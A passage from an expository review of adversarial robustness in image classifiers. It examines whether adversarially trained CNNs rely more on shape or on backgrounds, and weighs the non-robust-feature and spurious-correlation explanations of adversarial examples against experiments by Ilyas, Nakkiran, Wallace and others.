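Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen also examined the filters in their robust networks. Those in AlexNet and GoogLeNet had become much smoother, which helps to block pixel-level noise. The filters' total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ, fell by about 40% in these two networks but rose slightly in the ResNet-50.

They then used Network Dissection, which compares where each internal channel of a network is active with image regions that people have labelled with about 1,400 concepts. Each channel gets the label of the concept whose regions best overlap its active areas. In AlexNet, adversarial training more than doubled the number of colour detectors and reduced the number of object detectors by 28%. Within the object category, the robust network had 30 fewer dog channels, 13 fewer cat channels and 11 fewer person channels, but 40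 more sky channels and 12 more ceiling channels.

Skies and ceilings are typical backgrounds, so this result is suggestive, but counting detectors does not measure how much the final prediction depends on them. When the researchers switched off one channel at a time, they found that "texture" channels in the robust AlexNet mattered about equally for recognising shapes and textures. A "sky" channel may likewise do more than detect sky, and might even help to separate an object from its surroundings.

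A preference for simple patterns does not necessarily favour the background. In the planted-cue experiments, it made networks use the digit instead of the vehicle because the digit, the spurious cue, was simpler. But in the classification model that Wang and colleagues analyse, strong ℓ∞ perturbations increase reliance on whichever feature is easier to separate, which helps if that feature is the object.

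### The inequality phenomenon

Robust networks may also depend on fewer parts of the image. In *Inequality phenomenon in ℓ∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a few features dominate each prediction after ℓ∞-adversarial training. This imbalance, which they call the inequality phenomenon, grows with the attack budget.

They measure it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. First they compute an attribution for each pixel, for example the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. With n attributions sorted from smallest to largest, φ₁ to φₙ, the coefficient is

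Gini = (1/n) · [n + 1 − 2 · Σ(n + 1 − i)φᵢ / Σφᵢ]

If four pixels have equal attributions, the result is 0. If one pixel has all the attribution, the result is 0.75, the maximum for four pixels. For a large image, the maximum is close to 1.

*Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) repeated the measurement on ResNet-18s. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ℓ∞ training raised the coefficient from 0.544 to 0.933. On the small images of CIFAR-100, the coefficient rose only from 0.530 to 0.666. These increases fit the theory for linear models, in which ℓ∞ training resembles the Lasso and sets many weights to zero.

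Researchers disagree about whether it is good for attributions to be concentrated on a few pixels. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) presents this as an advantage, because an explanation that highlights only a few pixels is easier to read. Duan and colleagues regard it as a weakness. They found that they could easily fool robust models by covering the pixels with the highest attributions with random noise or small blank squares.

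In the ImageNet-100 replication, adding noise to the most important pixels gave the robust network an error rate of around 70%. A modified adversarial training method, which pushes the network's gradients towards those of a standard network, lowered the error rate to around 10%. It also reduced the Gini coefficient to as low as 0.694, while accuracy under attack fell by only about two points, so robustness does not require such extreme concentration.

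The evidence that a robust model depends on a single cue is weak. On ImageNet-100, the robust network was also more vulnerable than the standard one to noise on randomly chosen pixels, so part of the damage does not come from disrupting the important pixels. On CIFAR-100, the robust network withstood both the noise and the blank squares better than the standard network, even though its attributions were more concentrated.

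Pixels are also the wrong unit for most cues, because a cue such as a bill or a bird feeder covers many neighbouring pixels. The regional Gini coefficient, which first adds up the attributions within square blocks, might be a better measure. On ImageNet-100 it rose from 0.328 to 0.565, and the modified training hardly reduced it.

Neither coefficient depends on where the important pixels are, so a network that relies mainly on a bird's bill could have the same score as one that relies mainly on a feeder. A network that relies on a wide, even sky might have a low score because its attribution is spread over thousands of pixels.

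### Shape bias and reliance on backgrounds

The cue-conflict test cannot show whether a model uses the background in ordinary photographs, because its objects came from photographs with white backgrounds. An image of a cat with elephant skin, for example, contains no lawn, lake or sky that would suggest a class. A model could classify every test image by shape and still depend heavily on backgrounds when they are present.

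Tests suggest that robust models can use shape more without relying less on backgrounds. The robust ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 70% had an ℓ2 budget of 3, and robust ResNets with that budget relied more on backgrounds in most of the noise and background tests. Hesse and colleagues found more use of shape but reported no gain in object focus, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with networks whose training images imitate the development of human vision from infancy. The robust network's shape bias was lower than that of these networks and well below the human range. The networks with the human-like training internally grouped images combining an abstract shape with a scene by shape, while the robust network, like the standard one, grouped them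 mainly by scene. The study trained only one network of each kind, so the differences could partly reflect chance.

Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias, frequency use and the width of the frequency channel in 48 ResNet-50s, including robust ones trained at increasing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. None of these properties predicted performance across all their tests. Models with more shape bias tended to have lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

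Gavrikov and Keuper's results on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that are unusually hard for models to classify, bear more directly on spurious cues. Researchers often blame failures on such photographs on spurious correlations. Only networks with a strong texture bias improved much on ImageNet-A, so Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the misleading cues have more to do with shape than with texture. That is possible, but the most shape-biased networks are also the least accurate on ordinary photographs, which would lower their scores on hard ones whatever cues they used.

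## What the results mean for the non-robust-feature account

Robust models use shape more than standard models do, yet most of them also seem to depend more on backgrounds. This dependence can fit the idea that adversarial examples come from predictive but fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed that idea, sort features only by whether an attacker can reverse them, and backgrounds are mostly hard to reverse. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious correlations.

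### Training on robust features alone

Ilyas and colleagues ran two main experiments, in which they altered the training images and kept the training method standard. In one, they asked whether a network becomes robust without seeing any attacks if its training images contain only robust features. For CIFAR-10, they made such images in four steps:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
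2. For each training image, they picked another training image at random as a starting point.
3. They adjusted the starting image's pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to the original image.
4. They gave the result the original image's label.

Because they picked the starting image without regard to the label, whatever remains of it should not help to predict the label. The useful patterns should be the ones the robust network responds to. As a control, they built another dataset in the same way from a standard network. They then tested all the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

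| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ2 attack, budget 0.25 | Under ℓ2 attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images built from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training can produce a moderately robust network if the data lack most of the fragile patterns. The network is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because its robustness does not fully carry over to ordinary photographs. When attacks could perturb images by at most 0.25, its accuracy was 62.5% on new images built in the same way as the training images, compared with about 48% on ordinary ones.

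This procedure does not remove backgrounds, so a dataset of robust features may contain many spurious ones. If the robust network responds to the sky behind an aeroplane, the procedure adds whatever pattern produces that response, and a network trained on the resulting dataset can learn it.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The other experiment tests whether a network can learn from fragile patterns alone. The researchers chose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one in the list, so that dogs became frogs. They perturbed the image, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, until a standard network assigned it to the target class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the result is a photograph of a dog labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images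 with correct labels:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets set by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10%. The fixed-rule result is more surprising, because everything a person can see in the training images would lead to the wrong label on the test images. A network that had learned what dogs look like would label every test dog a frog. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the label required by the rule 16.2% of the time.

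When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, these figures became 5.8% and 65.5%. The new network had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. The useful information in the original experiment therefore came from patterns that the standard network used and the robust one mostly did not.

The random-target result is easier to explain without non-robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh shows that a perturbation can add a faint trace of a robust feature to an image. When targets are random, the image's visible features are unrelated to the label, so even a faint trace helps predict it. The fixed rule prevents this, because the trace is too weak to outweigh a visible feature that favors a different label.

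The account also explains why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. Attacks designed for the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from those images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account but credits it with explaining this transfer well.

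### Adversarial examples without useful features

Some adversarial examples do not come from fragile features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed attacks that fool one network while leaving the predictions of ten others unchanged. His attacks fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his attacks, the new network gave the correct label for 2.5% of test images and followed the rule for 75.9%, which suggests that the perturbations contained almost nothing another network could use.

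Nakkiran also trained a network to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from about −1 to 1, and a simple classifier could withstand perturbations of 0.9. But a ResNet-18 that had fitted nearly all 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones, failed on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The vulnerability came from overfitting, since the data had no fragile pattern to learn.

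In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist. They claim only that fixing them would not remove the vulnerability that comes from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations, and separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

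Nakkiran's replication with ordinary attacks also suggests that the strength of the original result depends on the attack. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of test images and followed the rule for 40.4%, so the visible features had more influence than the perturbations. With ℓ2 perturbations, it gave the correct label slightly more often than it followed the rule (33.2% versus 27.3%).

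In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unperturbed, mislabelled images, and it still generalised to the original test set. He concludes that the experiment with perturbed images is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues answer that a model's errors also carry information about features, and they give the example of a spurious cue. A mediocre network may associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse in a green field as a frog. A new network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it classify real frogs. Learning a useful pattern from wrong labels therefore does not show that the pattern belongs to the object.

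### Robust or fragile, core or spurious

Like the picture of a duck on a lake, a photograph of an airliner in flight can contain all four kinds of feature:

| | Core | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The outline of the wings and tail | The blue sky |
| Non-robust | Faint panel lines on the fuselage | A compression trace left by the website that most of the aeroplane pictures came from |

Ilyas and colleagues distinguish between the rows of this table but not between the columns, so their account does not predict whether a robust model will rely more on the wings or on the sky.

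Their mathematical model makes this explicit. It has two classes, with opposite means for each feature. If the features are independent, standard training gives each one a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. For small ℓ2 budgets, and after a slight simplification of the problem, adversarial training keeps the means and replaces each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where 1/λ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. As an invented example, give the panel lines a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and the blueness of the sky a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Each is equally good at identifying the class, and standard training gives them equal influence on the average score. When 1/λ is 0.1, the variances become 0.137 and 1.19, and the panel lines' share of the average score falls from 50% to 8%.

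In this example, adversarial training makes the model rely more on a spurious feature. But if the faint feature were the compression trace and the strong one the outline of the wings, the same calculation would show the model relying less on a spurious feature. The account is therefore compatible with either a larger or a smaller background gap in robust models.

A visible object can belong in more than one cell. Nakkiran suggests that an attack meant to turn a dog into an aeroplane may make the whole picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker raise the blue channel of a CIFAR-10 image by about 4 levels out of 255. That could fool a network that responds sharply to small changes in blueness, although nobody would mistake the result for a sky. Whether the sky is robust or fragile evidence therefore depends on the network.

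The formal definition has a related weakness. According to Nakkiran, every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all natural images and differs only on perturbed ones, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) builds others by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. For example, the blueness of the sky plus a large amount of fragile noise would count as a non-robust feature, even though only the blueness is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues reply that features like Goh's could not explain the fixed-rule experiment, because the perturbations would reverse only the useless part.

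### The causal explanation

The claim that vulnerability comes from spurious correlations is about the columns of the table. Zhang and colleagues argue for it with a diagram that divides the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which includes every other cause and is independent of content.

In this diagram, style and label are independent and become dependent only once the image is known. Suppose a photograph is dark, either because the animal in it is black or because someone took it at night. Learning that it was taken at noon makes a black animal more likely, even though the time of day has no effect on the animal's colour.

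Zhang and colleagues then write the probability of a label Y for an image X as a sum over possible styles s:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

An attack could change either factor. Changing the first would require visibly changing the image's style, which small perturbations rarely do. The paper concludes that attacks work through the second factor, the link between style and label.

Much of the conclusion comes from an assumption. Zhang and colleagues reason that if a perturbation changed anything relevant to the task, people would change their answers too, so whatever it changes must be a nuisance factor. This rules out fragile core features in advance, such as the panel lines, which belong to the aeroplane whether or not people notice them. They cite the mislabelled-image experiment as support, but it shows only that the learned patterns are faint and predictive, which is true of both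 the panel lines and the compression trace.

The diagram also leaves out the kind of correlation that background tests measure. In Waterbirds, the background alone predicts the label for 95% of the training images. If style were independent of content, as the diagram requires, the background would not help predict the label. The term "spurious correlation" means different things in the causal argument and the background experiments.

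Tang and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to hidden causes that are "imperceptible in general", so results about lakes and skies hardly affect their argument. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* is easier to compare with the evidence because it names backgrounds, colours and even camera angles as possible causes. If ordinary backgrounds were a main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce reliance on them, but under ℓ2 attacks it mostly seems to increase it.

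A method designed to remove spurious correlations might strengthen some of them. Zhang and colleagues note that their method for removing the link between style and label resembles ordinary adversarial training. They validated it by measuring accuracy under attack, which a model can improve by relying on a background that the attack can't easily alter.

### The contrapositive argument

Moayeri and colleagues write that their findings "create tension with the contrapositive" of the argument that spurious features cause vulnerability. The contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not B, then not A", and a statement and its contrapositive are always both true or both false. The difficulty is that the earlier argument could mean either of two things:

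| Claim | Contrapositive | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| If a model relies on spurious features, it is vulnerable | If a model is not vulnerable, it does not rely on spurious features | A robust model that relies on spurious features |
| If a model is vulnerable, it relies on spurious features | If a model does not rely on spurious features, it is not vulnerable | A vulnerable model that relies only on core features |

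Robust models that depend on backgrounds, and the planted colour cue that raised accuracy under attack, are evidence against the claim that models relying on spurious features are vulnerable. But a paper that calls spurious correlations the origin of vulnerability is more naturally read as saying that vulnerable models rely on spurious features. No robust model can be a counterexample to that claim, because it is only about vulnerable models.

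Nakkiran's black and white images come closer to a counterexample to the causal view, since the network was still vulnerable even though overall brightness was the only real predictor of the label. A defender of that view could reply that the network had memorised random pixel noise, which is a kind of spurious cue within the training set.

Robustness is also a matter of degree. The models that Moayeri and colleagues tested are less vulnerable than standard ones but still fail under many attacks. Adversarial training could make a model less vulnerable by reducing its reliance on fragile spurious cues, such as compression traces, while increasing its reliance on backgrounds, such as skies. This could happen even if fragile spurious cues had caused much of the model's original vulnerability.

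Moayeri and colleagues concede most of this. They acknowledge that the spurious features that help robust models may differ from those that earlier papers blamed for vulnerability, and they call the earlier claims incomplete. They seem right to conclude that some spurious correlations may make a model more vulnerable and others less vulnerable.

It is less clear why they list Ilyas and colleagues among the researchers who trace vulnerability to spurious features. The 2019 paper traces it to non-robust features, which may be part of the object. An experiment challenging that claim would need to show that networks remain vulnerable without learning any useful non-robust features. Nakkiran showed this for an artificial dataset, but background tests do not measure this.

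### Learning from plausible counterfactuals

If adversarial perturbations contain useful features, one can ask whether a model that learns from them also picks up spurious cues. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, from May 2025, provides some evidence. A counterfactual image is a minimally altered image that a classifier assigns to a different class. A plausible one must also resemble real images of that class. The researchers made theirs by minimising

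‖x′ − x‖₂² + γL(x′, t) − τq(x′, t) + β‖x′ − x‖₀

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and t the target class. The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes the classifier choose the target. The function q estimates how typical the altered image is of the target class, and the last term counts the altered values, so that most stay the same. The constants γ, τ and β set the balance.

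As in the mislabelled-image experiment, they labelled each altered image with its target class, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the results and tested it on unmodified images. They used Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals, where big dogs mostly appear outdoors and small dogs indoors:

| Training images | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | SpuCoAnimals, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 87.6% | 65.0% | 83.1% |
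| ℓ2 adversarial | 86.1% | 56.6% | 78.1% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 86.0% | 61.7% | 79.4% |
| Older type of counterfactual, ℓ2 | 88.6% | 63.0% | 79.0% |
| Plausible counterfactual | 86.5% | 76.1% | 81.8% |

On Waterbirds, plausible counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points over standard training (the paper reports 12%). The worst group was still about ten points below the average, so "removes" is too strong. The paper claims an advantage over standard training only for Waterbirds. On SpuCoAnimals, worst-group accuracy was 65.6% with standard training and between 56% and 58% with the adversarial images and the older counterfactuals.

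The adversarial results matter more for the non-robust-feature account. Models that learned from adversarial perturbations had lower worst-group accuracy than models with standard training on both datasets, although their average accuracy on Waterbirds was within two points of the standard models'. They probably learned background cues from the perturbations, which came from a classifier that used backgrounds. That gives the causal view some support, since at least some of the fragile features in these datasets appear to be spurious. Alternatively, the perturbations may simply have carried less information about the animals.

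The study cannot show why the plausible counterfactuals did better, because they differ from the older ones in both plausibility and the small number of altered values, and the main comparison does not separate the two. Plausibility is not an obvious explanation, because a typical waterbird picture has water in it. The researchers also cite saliency maps that highlight the animals, but similar maps did not reveal the large differences between models in the RIVAL10 noise tests.

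The description of the labels is inconsistent too. The paper defines the target as always different from the true class, but also says the researchers chose targets at random so that visible features would not predict the label. With two classes, these cannot both be true. If the target always differs, the visible features predict the wrong label every time, which makes the task much harder to learn.

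Since none of this is adversarial training, the results say little about whether robust models rely on backgrounds.

### Whether robust features are human features

The evidence is mixed on the claim that robust models use the features people use. Robust models recognise more silhouettes and depend less on texture, as the claim predicts. But they also mistake feeders for hummingbirds, and most lose more accuracy than standard models when the background changes.

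The non-robust-feature account does not require that adversarially robust models rely less on spurious correlations. Ilyas and colleagues argue that training models to be both robust and interpretable will require human priors, or preferences for the features people use. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that ℓp perturbations are a very small part of what models should withstand.

Training with a small attack budget teaches a model to ignore only tiny changes. People also ignore many large changes, such as a carpet replacing the lawn behind a dog. Training with a larger ℓp budget would not teach a model to ignore these, because a budget big enough to replace the lawn would usually also let the attacker erase the dog.
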